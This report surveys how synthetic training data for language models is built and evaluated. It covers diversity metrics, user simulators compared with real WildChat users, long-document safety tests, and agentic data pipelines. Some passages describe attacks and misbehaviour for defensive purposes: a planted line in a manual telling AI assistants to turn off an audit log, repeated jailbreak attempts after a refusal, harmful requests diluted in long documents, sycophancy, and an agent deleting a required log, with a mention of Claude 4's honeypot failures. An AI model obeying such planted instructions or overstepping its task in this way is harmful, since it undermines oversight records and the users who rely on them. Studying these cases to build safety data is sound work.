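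The density factor increases distances in crowded parts of the pool. Yang and colleagues include it because math and code examples lie close together in embedding space, but a model can still learn different things from them. If an example's neighbors in the pool are 25 times closer, its distances count five times as much. This could be a problem with generated data, where a region may be crowded because of mode collapse. NovelSum would then give extra weight to the kinds of output the generator produces most often.

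### How much the 0.97 means

The deliberately repetitive datasets make the test easier. The paper counts 53 datasets, but three come from a selection method based on NovelSum itself and are excluded from the correlations. Of the other 50, 24 consist of copied examples. Five of the methods used for the remaining 26 select from the shared pool without copying, and the paper gives average results for each. Across those five averages, NovelSum's correlation with performance is about 0.79 for Llama and 0.78 for Qwen, while the Vendi Score's is −0.13 for Llama. Five points can't give a precise estimate, but they suggest that both measures are less reliable for choosing between reasonable datasets than the headline figures imply.

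Yang and colleagues also varied NovelSum's settings on the same Llama results. Raising α to 2 lowered the correlation to 0.81, and raising β to 1 lowered it to 0.76. Both are below the correlation for the best existing measure. The Qwen result is a better check, although it uses the same pool and benchmarks.

Some datasets may also have differed in quality. With Qwen, 100 examples from the shared pool, copied 100 times each, produced a slightly better student than 10,000 examples from Dolly. The quality or style of the responses is a more plausible explanation than diversity.

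The selection experiment is more convincing than the correlations because it used the score to choose training data. NovelSelect, the selection method, repeatedly adds the example that contributes most to NovelSum. The Llama model trained on the selected data scored 6.47 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.18 for random selection and 6.33 for the best alternatives. On AlpacaEval it scored 78.1, compared with 75.5 for random selection and 75.9 for the best alternative. These gains are modest and are averaged over three runs.

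### When one model writes all the responses

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, controlled response quality more closely. They collected 117,000 instructions and had one 70-billion-parameter model write new responses to all of them. They then built datasets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples that varied in topics, descriptive tags or tokens, and trained models on them, mainly Llama 2 7B.

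Among the 10,000-example datasets, the strongest correlation between student performance and any measure of the instructions was 0.42, for self-BLEU. Measures of the responses correlated more strongly with performance, at 0.73 for average length and 0.58 for token entropy. Length could explain the entropy result, since a correlation of 0.8 between length and entropy would produce the 0.58. The team therefore ran a further experiment that kept responses close to 500 tokens, and more varied responses still produced better students.

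However, selecting responses for variety in whole words instead of tokens left no clear relationship, so it's uncertain what kind of variety helped. Selecting instructions for a wider range of tokens lowered students' scores at all three sizes. The model that wrote the responses also judged the students, which may have favored those that imitated it most closely.

### Seven datasets of math problems

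*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026) scores a dataset against a reference, so its diversity score measures what this report calls coverage.

Suppose the generated set and the reference have the same number of items. Let f be the average distance from each generated item to its nearest reference item. Let W be the average distance when each generated item has to be paired with a different reference item, using the pairing that makes the average as small as possible. If κ is the average distance between reference items, then

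fidelity = e^(−f/κ) and diversity = e^(−(W − f)/κ).

For example, suppose a reference set has four unrelated prompts, each at a distance of 1 from the others, and a generator writes one of them four times. Every copy matches a reference prompt exactly, so f is 0 and fidelity is 1. But only one copy can be paired with its match, and the other three are paired with prompts at a distance of 1, so W is 0.75. Since κ is also 0.75 (counting each item's zero distance to itself), diversity is e^(−1), or about 0.37.

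The team varied diversity by changing how many GSM8K problems they used as seeds. For the least diverse dataset, they took 0.1% of the training problems, or about seven, and had GPT-4.1 rewrite each one roughly a thousand times. For the most diverse, they took 10% and asked for nine rewrites of each. A GPT-5 model wrote the solutions. The seven datasets were nearly the same size, with the most diverse about 10% smaller than the least diverse.

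Llama 3.2 1B was trained on each dataset and tested on GSM8K. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.973 with diversity and −0.670 with fidelity, though the correlation with fidelity was not statistically significant.

With only seven datasets, both correlations are very uncertain. A standard 95% interval around 0.973 runs from about 0.82 to almost 1, and the one around −0.670 runs from −0.95 to 0.17, so fidelity may matter too. A bigger limitation is that the datasets differ only in the number of seeds, so anything that rises steadily with that number would also have a high correlation. A developer who already knows the number of seeds may learn little more from the score.

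More seeds also mean more human-written material. Wang and colleagues argue that diversity matters more than additional GSM8K problems, because a student model trained on rewrites of every training problem did better than one trained on the originals. But GPT-5's step-by-step solutions could also explain the improvement.

The reference set consists of rewritten GSM8K training problems, and the test comes from the same benchmark. The experiment is therefore good evidence that covering a target improves performance on that target, but it doesn't test whether variety helps elsewhere. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* found a similar pattern with chest X-rays and handwritten digits. Image measures that used no reference set correlated little with classifier performance, while a measure that compares the images with a reference set correlated more strongly.

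### Letting a language model do the clustering

*On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (Chen, Waheed and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier approach, LLM Cluster-agent, in which a language model judges variety directly. The model first lists attributes that distinguish the texts, then sorts ten random texts into clusters and checks the clustering. The score for each round is the number of clusters divided by the number of texts per cluster, so five clusters of two texts score 2.5 and ten clusters of one text score 10. The final score is the average over 5,000 rounds.

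Chen and colleagues generated textbook-style passages and other texts from up to 620,000 Wikipedia topics, then pretrained models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters on a mix of real and generated text. Higher diversity scores were associated with better results on eight benchmarks, before and after fine-tuning. But some comparisons also changed which model generated the text, and text from GPT-4o may be better than text from GPT-3.5 for reasons other than diversity.

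The amount of distinct text also varied. In one comparison, the smallest generated dataset had 0.58 billion tokens and the largest 4.43 billion, but the team weighted both as 4.5 billion tokens in training, so the student trained on the smallest nearly eight times and the largest about once. Repetition can't fully explain the results, though, because both the diversity score and performance stopped improving or fell when the team generated too many passages per topic.

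Later studies mostly use fine-tuning and control dataset size more tightly. Schaffelder and Gatt point out that Chen and colleagues' benchmarks don't measure how varied a student model's output is, and say it remains unclear whether less varied output makes a model less robust.

### Style against topic

A single diversity score may not show which kind of variety is useful. *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli et al., 2026) tested topic and style diversity separately for intent classification, which means identifying what a user wants from a message such as "Can I change my flight?"

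Topic attributes included the destination and the number of travelers. Style attributes described how the user writes, such as in formal questions, short keywords, slang or aggressive demands. The team generated 1,000 conversations for each condition and trained two small models. The table shows accuracy on private trip-planning conversations and on a public dataset.

| Attributes in the prompt | Llama, private | DistilRoBERTa, private | Llama, public | DistilRoBERTa, public |
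|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 63.4% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Topic | 71.5% | 59.5% | 76.6% | 76.4% |
| Style | 75.1% | 66.2% | 78.1% | 81.3% |
| Topic and style | 72.2% | 67.1% | 77.4% | 78.5% |

Style attributes did better than topic attributes in all four comparisons. The topic attributes mostly changed names and numbers, so this is weak evidence against more substantial kinds of topic variety. Label quality also mattered. After the team filtered the data generated without attributes to remove messages that didn't match their assigned intent, DistilRoBERTa reached 66.1% and 80.8%, almost as high as with style attributes.

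Another experiment shows how uniform style can harm a student model's performance. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues trained a classifier on generated data for two intents and human-written data for the rest. Its average F1 score on those two intents was 0.38, compared with 0.84 when all the training data was generated. They conclude that the classifier had learned to recognize the two intents by the generator's style.

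### Comparing the reported correlations

| Measure | Outcome | Datasets | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU of instructions | Chat benchmarks | 10,000 examples each | 0.42 |
| NovelSum | Chat benchmarks | 50 (Llama), 25 (Qwen) | 0.97, 0.90 |
| Diversity against a reference | Grade-school math | 7 | 0.97 |
| G-Vendi | Unseen math and NLI benchmarks | 300 subsets | 0.90, 0.89 |
| Feature Activation Coverage | Toxicity detection and other tasks | Eight generation methods | 0.72 to 0.95 |

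These figures can't be used to rank the measures because the datasets, student models and tests all differ. G-Vendi's correlation comes from a stronger study design than the 0.97 from seven math datasets, but elsewhere a higher G-Vendi score has not always meant a better model. On the private trip-planning data, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues found that the topic-only dataset had a higher G-Vendi score than the dataset without attributes (9.36 against 9.21) but produced a less accurate DistilRoBERTa model.

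Several confounds can raise all of these correlations. A dataset with more seeds may also have better seeds, or include harder problems that teach the student more. Broader data is more likely to contain something close to the test questions. In each case, diversity would predict performance without improving it, and adding varied but easy or irrelevant examples wouldn't help.

### From these benchmarks to alignment behavior

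Chat benchmarks average scores over mostly ordinary requests. If one kind of situation makes up 0.1% of the test, a model that fails it every time loses only 0.1% of the available points. So a diversity score that correlates highly with the average may still predict poorly how a model handles the rare situations that alignment data often targets.

Math problems have a correct answer, so accuracy is a reasonable summary of performance. Safety needs at least two measures because training that reduces harmful answers can also increase refusals of harmless requests, as it did in López-Ávila and colleagues' experiment. More varied output doesn't guarantee safer behavior. In Schaffelder and Gatt's experiments, combining generators had mixed effects on safety.

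The classification result suggests a risk for safety training. If a developer generates all the harmful requests with one model and takes the harmless ones from real users, the student may learn to refuse anything that sounds generated. The developer can check for this by testing the student on generated harmless requests and human-written harmful ones.

A direct test of a diversity score for alignment would compare datasets of equal size whose responses come from the same source, then measure both kinds of failure in scenarios that a separate team wrote. Reliably distinguishing a 3% failure rate from a 5% one would take about 1,500 independent scenarios per student, nearly twice the number of instructions in AlpacaEval 2.

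## How generated prompts differ from real users' conversations

A generated dataset can score well on diversity even if none of its simulated users behave like real ones. Researchers check for this by comparing generated conversations with logs of real ones. In most of these studies, a user simulator (a model that plays the user) receives a goal taken from a real conversation and talks to an assistant. The researchers then compare how the simulator and the real person pursued that goal.

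### The reference conversations

Most comparisons use WildChat, whose original release has about a million real conversations with chatbots. These conversations all involve GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 and date from April 2023 to May 2024, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026). A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. LMSYS-Chat-1M is a similar collection of a million conversations.

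Neither WildChat nor LMSYS is a random sample of today's users. Their users were often talking to much weaker models, and habits may have changed since. Nearly half of the 1,821 WildChat-4.8M conversations that Huang (2026) selected for *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* came from 2023. The mix of topics is also particular to these services. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a model label about 100,000 LMSYS conversations. Programming accounted for 13%, and health, fitness, beauty and self-care together for 1.2%. Another 4% were questions about the model itself, which suggests that some people were only trying it out.

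Researchers then narrow the sample further. For *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) combined LMSYS with the non-toxic part of WildChat, kept English conversations of at least five turns, and selected about 1,000 that stayed on one task. These filters suit a study of how people get help with a task, but they remove many of the abusive and harmful requests that safety training needs. Liu and colleagues also warn that the data may not represent current use.

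### What simulated users do differently

Prompted simulators tend to continue conversations for longer than real users do. In *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026), real multi-turn WildChat conversations averaged 4.31 turns, while those simulated by a model prompted with a persona and a goal averaged 7.85.

The evidence on message length conflicts. Tennenholtz and colleagues found that real messages were longer than simulated ones, at 113 words compared with 75. Liu and colleagues found that real users wrote 150 words over a whole conversation, while prompted simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102. The studies probably disagree because their samples differ. In the first study, the longest message in a real conversation averaged 252 words, so some people probably pasted in documents or code, which a simulator doesn't have.

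Real users also reveal what they want more gradually than simulated ones. Jeong and colleagues hid the last user message in 998 WildChat conversations and asked GPT-5 to reconstruct it from everything before it. GPT-5 Mini then scored both versions from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and how little information they gave at once. Real messages averaged 4.07 for user-likeness and reconstructed ones 2.94, with the largest gap in how gradually they gave information. The reconstructed message won only 12% of the comparisons, even though GPT-5 could see how that person had been writing. Because the score rewards brevity and informality, it would penalize a realistic message from someone who writes long, formal requests.

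Real and simulated users also have different goals. Liu and colleagues found that real users mostly look for information or ask the chatbot to write something, while simulated users more often ask for advice on how to do it. In conversations about job applications, real people asked for a résumé, while GPT-4o-mini, playing a user, asked how to improve one.

Simulated users disclose more about their relationships, past actions and plans than real users do, and a more specific persona widens the difference. Liu and colleagues tested three models, first as "a human user" and then with a persona written for the task, such as an adult recently diagnosed with diabetes. With all three, the task-specific persona moved disclosure further from the real pattern, because the model mentions the facts the persona gives it. For GPT-5.2, the distance rose from 58 to 91.5, where 0 means the distributions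 match.

Simulated users also gave much more positive feedback and expressed joy more often than real users. A student model trained on these conversations would get few examples of users who ignore a good answer or just write "try again".

### Pushback and giving up

Huang tested whether simulated users react to disagreement. In each selected conversation, the assistant had either challenged or endorsed a position the user held. Simulators received the conversation up to that point and wrote the next message. A language model then classified whether each real or simulated message pushed back. The table covers cases where the user replied.

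| User | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| gpt-6-luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

The main simulator, gpt-6-luna, pushed back equally often in both cases. Its behavior depended much more on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a claim that a judge model considered false, gpt-6-luna objected 58.1% of the time, often arguing against the position it was supposed to hold. Real users objected 12.2% of the time.

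If simulated users mostly object when the assistant is wrong, training on their conversations could fail to teach a model to resist sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The model may learn that an objection means it made a mistake, and it would get little practice at keeping a correct answer when a mistaken user insists.

The size of the difference is uncertain. After a challenge, gpt-6-luna often claimed that the assistant had misread its request, and Huang estimates that about half of these replies were pushback. Counting them as pushback would reduce the shortfall in its reaction to a challenge from 12 points to between 5 and 8. The Claude results come from only about 200 conversations, and no human labeled the replies under Huang's definitions.

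Simulators are also poor at judging when a person would leave a conversation. Jeong and colleagues took 735 WildChat conversations that ended after eight turns and asked models, after each turn, whether the user would leave. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right turn 10.7% of the time, below the 12.5% expected from choosing one of the eight turns at random.

### Comparing whole populations of users

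A single simulated user can look plausible even when the simulated population is wrong, so Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compare distributions. They took 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and tested 24 simulators on the same goals, in four steps:

1. The simulator receives the goal of each real conversation and pursues it with a fixed assistant.
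2. A language model describes the user's behavior in each real and simulated conversation, including how the user makes requests, responds, gives context and writes.
3. The team embeds the descriptions and clusters them, as MAUVE does with texts, into 500 groups of similar behavior.
4. The team calculates each group's share of the real conversations, P, and of the simulated ones, Q, and compares the two.

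Their main measure is the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence,

JS = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M is the average of P and Q.

Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence can compare how real and simulated users are distributed across categories. It is 0 when the shares match and, with natural logarithms, 0.69 when no category contains both real and simulated users. For example, if 60% of real users are terse, 30% are detailed and 10% are effusive, while the simulated shares are 10%, 50% and 40%, the JS divergence is 0.16.

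Describing the behavior first is essential. When the team embedded the raw conversations instead, every simulator looked close to real users because the simulated conversations covered the same subjects.

Mehri and colleagues estimated the gap to expect between two groups of real users by matching each conversation with one in which a different person had a similar goal. The table compares this baseline with some of the simulators.

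| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b, trained on real user messages | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

With 5,000 conversations in each set and 500 groups, chance alone would produce a divergence of about 0.025. The two sets of real users are therefore almost indistinguishable by this measure, while even the best simulator is far from them. The study also reports KL divergences in each direction, but they are too small to be consistent with the JS figures under the stated formulas, probably because of how the team applied smoothing.

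Some of the gap may come from the assistant, because the real users talked to older OpenAI models and the simulated users talked to a recent Qwen model. A better assistant gives people less to complain about, and the baseline doesn't account for this because both of its groups used the older models. Liu and colleagues' comparison has the same problem. Huang's study largely avoids it because the real and simulated users reply to the same assistant message.

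Combining simulators helped a little when they behaved differently. Randomly choosing between GPT-5.4 and UserLM-8b for each writing conversation reduced the divergence to 0.401, slightly lower than with UserLM-8b alone.

### Why a trained assistant makes a poor user

Post-training rewards a model for being complete, polite and cooperative, and for finishing tasks. Users, by contrast, leave out details, change their minds and abandon conversations. A prompt to act like a user therefore has to counteract tendencies reinforced across a huge number of training examples.

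Jeong and colleagues found signs of this conflict in a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. They identified a direction in its activations that separates the user's perspective from the assistant's, and it pointed away from traits such as "accommodating", "rational" and "cooperative". The similarities were modest, so the user role is not simply the opposite of helpfulness. In a preliminary test by Mehri and colleagues, a small Qwen base model came closer to real users on writing tasks than its post-trained version, which also suggests that post-training contributes to the difference.

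Simulators also usually see the whole goal before writing their first message, so they can state every requirement at once, whereas a real person may discover some requirements only after reading a draft. Simulators also know more than many users. When Huang told gpt-6-luna to use only knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed, the rate at which it objected to endorsements of false claims fell from 56.6% to 41.3%, still well above the human rate.

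### Training a simulator on real user messages

The most direct remedy is to use SFT to train a user simulator, which learns to write the user's messages instead of the assistant's. A model first summarizes the user's goal in each real conversation. The simulator then learns to predict each user message from that goal and the conversation so far, and to produce a stop signal where the user stopped. To generate data, the developer gives the simulator a goal and has it talk to an assistant.

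UserLM-8b, a simulator of this kind, matched real users' goals, feedback and disclosure much more closely than the prompted models did in Liu and colleagues' tests, but was less reliable at ending conversations at the right point. It had trained on WildChat, which also supplied much of the test data, so these results and its scores in the distributional-gap study probably overstate how realistic it is. It also needed rules to prevent problems such as repeated messages. One limited every message to 25 words, so it could not produce the long pasted documents that real users sometimes send.

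Generated user messages are a doubtful substitute for real ones in training user simulators. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua trained one model on 10,000 generated Reddit comments and another on about 10,000 real ones, rewarding each for matching the comments in its own dataset. The reward rose steadily on the generated comments but barely moved on the real ones. The generated comments were also much more predictable to another language model. A developer who tested only on generated users could therefore mistake the rising reward for evidence that a simulator was realistic. The result may not fully transfer to conversations with an assistant, because Reddit comments are not requests to one.

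### Controlling a simulator without revealing the outcome

Developers often want to simulate a particular kind of user, such as someone who gets frustrated. A common method is trajectory conditioning. A model labels a complete conversation (for example, "the user ends up frustrated"), and the simulator learns to write the user's messages given that label. Tennenholtz and colleagues show that this biases the simulator, because the label depends partly on what the assistant did later in the conversation.

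In their example, a recommendation leads to a purchase 80% of the time if the assistant picks the right item and 20% if it picks the wrong one. The assistant in the logs picked each item half the time, so 50% of conversations ended in a purchase. If the developer draws outcome labels at that rate, the simulated success rate stays at 50% even for a new assistant that always picks the right item, whose real rate would be 80%.

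In a test with four shopping assistants, simulated users labeled as ending up frustrated became frustrated in 75% to 78% of conversations with each assistant. Such data would be of little use for teaching a model to calm people down, because the model's behavior would hardly affect whether they became frustrated.

Tennenholtz and colleagues propose conditioning the simulator on information that doesn't depend on the assistant's future actions. This could be a trait fixed before the conversation, such as low patience. The simulator could also predict the user's mood and intention before each message, using only the conversation so far. When they combined the two, simulated impatient users became frustrated in 38.6% of conversations with a verbose, dry assistant and 9.8% of those with an empathetic one. A third option keeps labels for the whole conversation but also gives the simulator the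 assistant's system prompt, so that it can learn how users respond to different assistants.

The next table shows how these methods affected conversations in WildChat.

| User | Turns | Highly detailed requests | Refining the request over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 4.31 | 11.5% | 48.4% |
| Prompted with a scenario | 8.62 | 41.2% | 17.8% |
| Same, with a length limit | 4.45 | 38.2% | 19.5% |
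| Trained on whole-conversation labels | 7.37 | 24.5% | 28.7% |
| Trained on turn-by-turn states | 4.78 | 21.1% | 30.2% |

The length limit corrected the number of turns but barely changed the unrealistic behavior. Turn-by-turn states brought the length close to the real figure without a limit. The paper claims that these states also correct the other distortions, but its table shows only small improvements over whole-conversation labels, and the simulated users still refined their requests much less often than real people.

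### Steering away from the assistant role

Steering changes a model's activations while it writes, without retraining it. To find a direction for the user role, Jeong and colleagues had Qwen reflect on each of 720 LMSYS conversations, once from the user's perspective and once from the assistant's. They recorded the activations at the start of each reflection and subtracted the assistant average from the user average. Both reflections concern the same conversation, so most of the topic's effect cancels out. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations pushes its output toward the user role.

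Steering at the most effective layers made requests much shorter and more casual. The improvement was smaller in a math-tutoring test that compared simulated students with real ones, where steering raised similarity from 2.61 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Without steering, a prompt with step-by-step reasoning, a profile of the real student and the right message length reached 3.50.

Strong steering also exaggerated the student role. Real students expressed doubt in 33.7% of messages and made mistakes in 9.7%. The unsteered simulator was already slightly above both figures, and strong steering raised its rates to 57.2% and 24.7%. Strong steering also made individual profiles less distinct, because the same vector pushes them all the same way. Steering could therefore make individual messages more realistic while reducing the diversity of simulated users.

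### Does a more realistic user produce a better assistant?

Suh and colleagues trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant with RL, changing only the user simulator each copy talked to. All four simulators came from the same 14-billion-parameter model. Three used role-playing prompts, and the fourth was trained on WildChat users' messages.

The team evaluated the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult conversations held out from WildChat. Each conversation has a checklist of about 11 requirements, and the assistant that meets more of them wins the comparison.

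| Simulator used in training | Checklist items met | Wins for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 68.4% |
| Simple role-play | 53.6% | 63.9% |
| Role-play after a real opening message | 56.6% | 60.0% |
| Role-play with a persona | 57.7% | 58.5% |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 61.5% | – |

The headline figure of 63.9% comes from a comparison with the simplest role-playing simulator. It falls to 58.5% against role-play with personas, so better prompting recovers some of the benefit. A larger role-playing model didn't significantly improve the assistant, but a larger fine-tuned simulator did.

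WildBench favors the fine-tuned simulator to some extent because both draw on WildChat. A study with 283 people provides more independent evidence. Participants worked on a writing task with two assistants side by side and chose the better response at each turn. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 57.3% of comparisons against the one trained with simple role-play. The role-play-trained assistant won 50.6% against the original assistant, which is indistinguishable from no improvement.

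On WildBench, the largest gains were in creative writing and role-playing, while math and coding showed no significant difference. The people in the study did only writing tasks, and no human judges compared the persona-trained assistant with the others. Both the training reward and the evaluation measured general response quality, so the experiment doesn't show that realistic users make an assistant safer.

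### Matching real use and covering rare cases

Realism has a drawback for alignment data, because a dataset that matches ordinary use will contain few serious situations. If a type of emergency makes up 0.1% of requests, 10,000 realistic conversations will include about ten examples of it. Tennenholtz and colleagues cite the lack of rare scenarios in logged conversations as a reason to build controllable simulators.

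As with MAUVE, a score for the overall gap from real users is almost no help here. If conversations are divided into the emergency and everything else, and the generated data otherwise matches real use, leaving out the emergency gives a JS divergence of only 0.0003. Raising its share to 5%, or 500 conversations, gives about 0.016. Both figures are below the differences Mehri and colleagues found between groups of real users. The score gets noticeably worse only when rare cases take up much more of the dataset. If situations that make up 1% of real use make up half of the dataset, the divergence is 0.19, even if every conversation is realistic.

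The two aims conflict less if the developer separates how often a situation occurs from how people behave in it:

P(situation and behavior) = P(situation) × P(behavior | situation).

A developer can include emergencies more often than they occur in real use while trying to keep the simulated users' messages realistic. For example, a user might still send a short, confused message that leaves out the most important symptom. A taxonomy or quota sets the mix of situations, and the developer compares simulated users with real ones within each situation. For evaluation, weights can undo the oversampling. If the share of emergencies rises from 0.1% to 5%, each emergency test conversation should count 0.02 times toward an estimate of average performance in real use. The developer should also report the emergency failure rate separately, since the average would barely reflect it.

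Real examples are scarcest where the developer most needs them. A situation that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about ten times in the original WildChat release, too few to show how much people in that situation vary. A simulator trained on ordinary requests has to extrapolate from them to the rare situation. WildChat is a collection of chats, so it is an even weaker guide to agentic failures like Claude 4's in the honeypot evaluations.

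These studies provide good evidence that realistic user behavior can improve an assistant. However, none of them compared an assistant trained on data matched to ordinary use with one trained on data with extra rare cases, so they don't estimate how much of the dataset should depart from the ordinary mix of situations.

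## Covering long conversations, long documents and tool use

Most datasets described so far pair one prompt with one response. But assistants also hold conversations over dozens of turns, read documents as long as books and operate software. In a long conversation, earlier remarks change what a later request means, and a user can keep pressing after a refusal. In a long document, the relevant sentence may be thousands of words from the request. With tools, a mistake can delete a file or send a payment.

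The table shows four forms of one request, to turn off the audit log (a record of who did what) on a payroll server.

| Form | Situation | What a good response depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Single question | A user asks how to turn off the log | Little beyond the words of the question |
| Late turn | The user asks this ten turns after mentioning that an auditor arrives tomorrow and some payments look bad | Connecting the request with the earlier remark |
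| Buried instruction | The user wants a summary of a 200-page manual, and a line on page 140 tells AI assistants to turn off the log | Recognizing that the line comes from the document and not from the user |
| Task with tools | An agent has to free disk space by morning, and the log is the largest file | Foreseeing the effect of deleting a file that the user never mentioned |

A topic taxonomy would put all four in the same leaf, so a dataset containing only the single question would count as covering that leaf.

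Small failure rates also add up over a conversation. If each attempt to talk a model out of a refusal has an independent 3% chance of working, a user who tries ten times has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Planning the moves before writing the dialogue

Conversations with different personas or topics may still follow the same course, in which the user explains a problem, the assistant solves it and the user says thanks. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson (2026) vary the course by planning each conversation before writing it. A small network samples a sequence of moves, such as a tutor probing what a student knows, explaining or redirecting. A large language model then writes one message for each move. Nine kinds of move over ten turns allow up to 3.5 billion sequences, too many for developers to list by hand.

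The planner is a generative flow network. It learns to sample each sequence x with probability R(x)/Z, where R(x) is the sequence's score and Z is the sum of all the scores. Suppose three sequences score 6, 3 and 1. A flow network should produce them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, whereas ordinary RL, which maximizes the expected score, would learn to produce the first every time.

The score measures resemblance to real conversations. One part compares features of the whole sequence, such as its length and the share of each move, with their averages in real data. The other part depends on how often each move follows the previous one in real data. Training minimizes

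(log Z + Σ log P(step) − log R(x))²,

where the sum runs over the steps in the sequence, and the network learns log Z along with the probabilities. If this is zero for every sequence, each one has exactly the intended probability.

Asthana and colleagues trained planners on 2,500 math-tutoring conversations and 1,040 emotional-support conversations. They compared these with a planner trained with RL on the same score, and with a language model that wrote whole conversations from examples and a scenario. The table shows the tutoring results with GPT-5.6 Terra writing the text. Coverage is how much of the range of real conversations the generated ones span, and fidelity is how many of the generated ones fall within that range. The last column shows, on a scale of 0 to 100, how well a classifier that ignored surface features such as message length separated generated conversations from real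 ones.

| Method | Coverage | Fidelity | Separation from real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.09 | 0.44 | 94.3 |
| RL planner | 0.17 | 0.81 | 94.8 |
| Flow network planner | 0.57 | 0.87 | 65.1 |
| Real conversations | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.7 |

The RL planner produced plausible conversations, but mostly of one kind. The flow network covered over three times as much of the range of real conversations, though a classifier could still tell its output from real ones. The paper's claim that the flow network beat every baseline on both main measures isn't quite right. For emotional-support conversations written by GPT-5.6 Terra, the RL planner's output was slightly harder to separate from real data than the flow network's when surface features were included (94.2 against 97.4).

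The team then trained simple classifiers on the generated tutoring data and tested them on real sessions. For predicting whether the student overcame their confusion, flow-network data gave an F1 score of 0.65, compared with 0.50 for data from the language model alone and 0.79 for real data. For predicting whether a session went off topic, flow-network data gave 0.50 and real data gave 0.89. Always guessing the more common answer gives 0.48, so the classifier learned almost nothing about this distinction from the generated conversations. The 0.48 also implies that the rarer answer applies to fewer than one session in ten.

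The planner imitates real conversations, so rare kinds of conversation are also rare in its output, but a developer can raise the score of the sequences they want more of. The method also needs real conversations with a label on every move, and these may not exist for cases such as a user slowly persuading an assistant to hide a financial loss. Asthana and colleagues haven't yet trained a language model on their data.

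Pressure can also depend on what the model does. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) includes test scenarios in which some follow-up turns run only if a referee model judges that the assistant has started to give way. A similar trigger could be useful in RL environments, where a fixed script might continue the pressure after the model has already agreed.

### Length, position and distractors in long documents

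Long documents are difficult for people to annotate, so developers often generate this training data too. *Command A* (2025) describes how an earlier model wrote questions and answers about randomly chosen fragments of long documents. The fragments came from within 8,192 tokens. Cohere then fine-tuned the new model, Command A, on sequences of 16,000 and 256,000 tokens in a ratio of three to one. This training should help a model find a passage in a long text, but questions about nearby fragments give it little practice at connecting a remark near the beginning with a request near the end.

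Safety tests vary long inputs more systematically. *LongGuard* (2026) describes inserting a short text, already labeled safe or unsafe, into a long neutral document and checking whether a safety classifier's verdict stays the same. The test varies the length and type of the neutral document and the position of the short text.

Adding filler to a harmful request lengthens the input and dilutes the request. A 100-token request makes up 10% of a 1,000-token input but only 0.1% of a 100,000-token input. LongGuard uses paired sets of examples to separate the effects of dilution and length. If dilution causes the failures, a developer's training data needs long documents with very little harmful text. If length itself causes them, the data also needs long documents with a lot of harmful text.

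Filler related to the harmful request may cause different failures from neutral filler. *LongSafety* (2025) pairs harmful instructions with documents on the same subject, such as a question about how to carry out a murder with an article about a city's murder rate. In its examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B complied when the instruction came before the document but responded safely when it came after. A few examples don't show how often this happens, but they are a good reason to include both orders in training data.

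Safety training on short contexts seems to transfer only partly to long ones. According to the summary of LongSafety's results in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), safety rates fell as inputs grew longer, and targeted training partly reversed the drop.

Adding longer prompts indiscriminately may not be enough. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) reports that safety training reduced a small Qwen model's harm score from 0.16 to 0.03, but only to 0.05 when the training included 1,970 Wikipedia-based questions. The paper suggests that longer prompts may give a less stable training signal about harm. These prompts had at most 1,000 words, so the experiment provides little evidence about book-length inputs. They were also mostly harmless questions, which give a model little practice at handling harm in long text. A dataset for that purpose would vary harm and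 length independently, so that the model can't use length as a clue to harm.

### Building a training example for an agent

Pipelines for agentic data have more parts to vary than pipelines for chat. The audit-log task could go through these steps:

1. Environment: a payroll server with a nearly full disk.
2. Tools: commands to list, compress, move and delete files, and to message an administrator.
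3. User goal: free 50 gigabytes by morning.
4. Conflict: the audit log is the largest file, and a policy document on the server requires the company to keep it for seven years.
5. Trajectory: the agent's messages, tool calls and results, in which it might read the policy, compress old backups and ask about the log.
6. Check: a program confirms that the log is intact and measures the free space, and a model judges whether the agent reported honestly what it did.

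Developers can now generate environments and tools in large numbers. *SynthTools* (2025) describes 73,883 validated tools in 6,800 environments, with 79,925 tasks whose results a program can verify. Models trained on this data improved on tests that included real software interfaces, so skills learned with invented tools can transfer to real ones. Models learn from this data how to use tools competently, but not how to judge when to stop.

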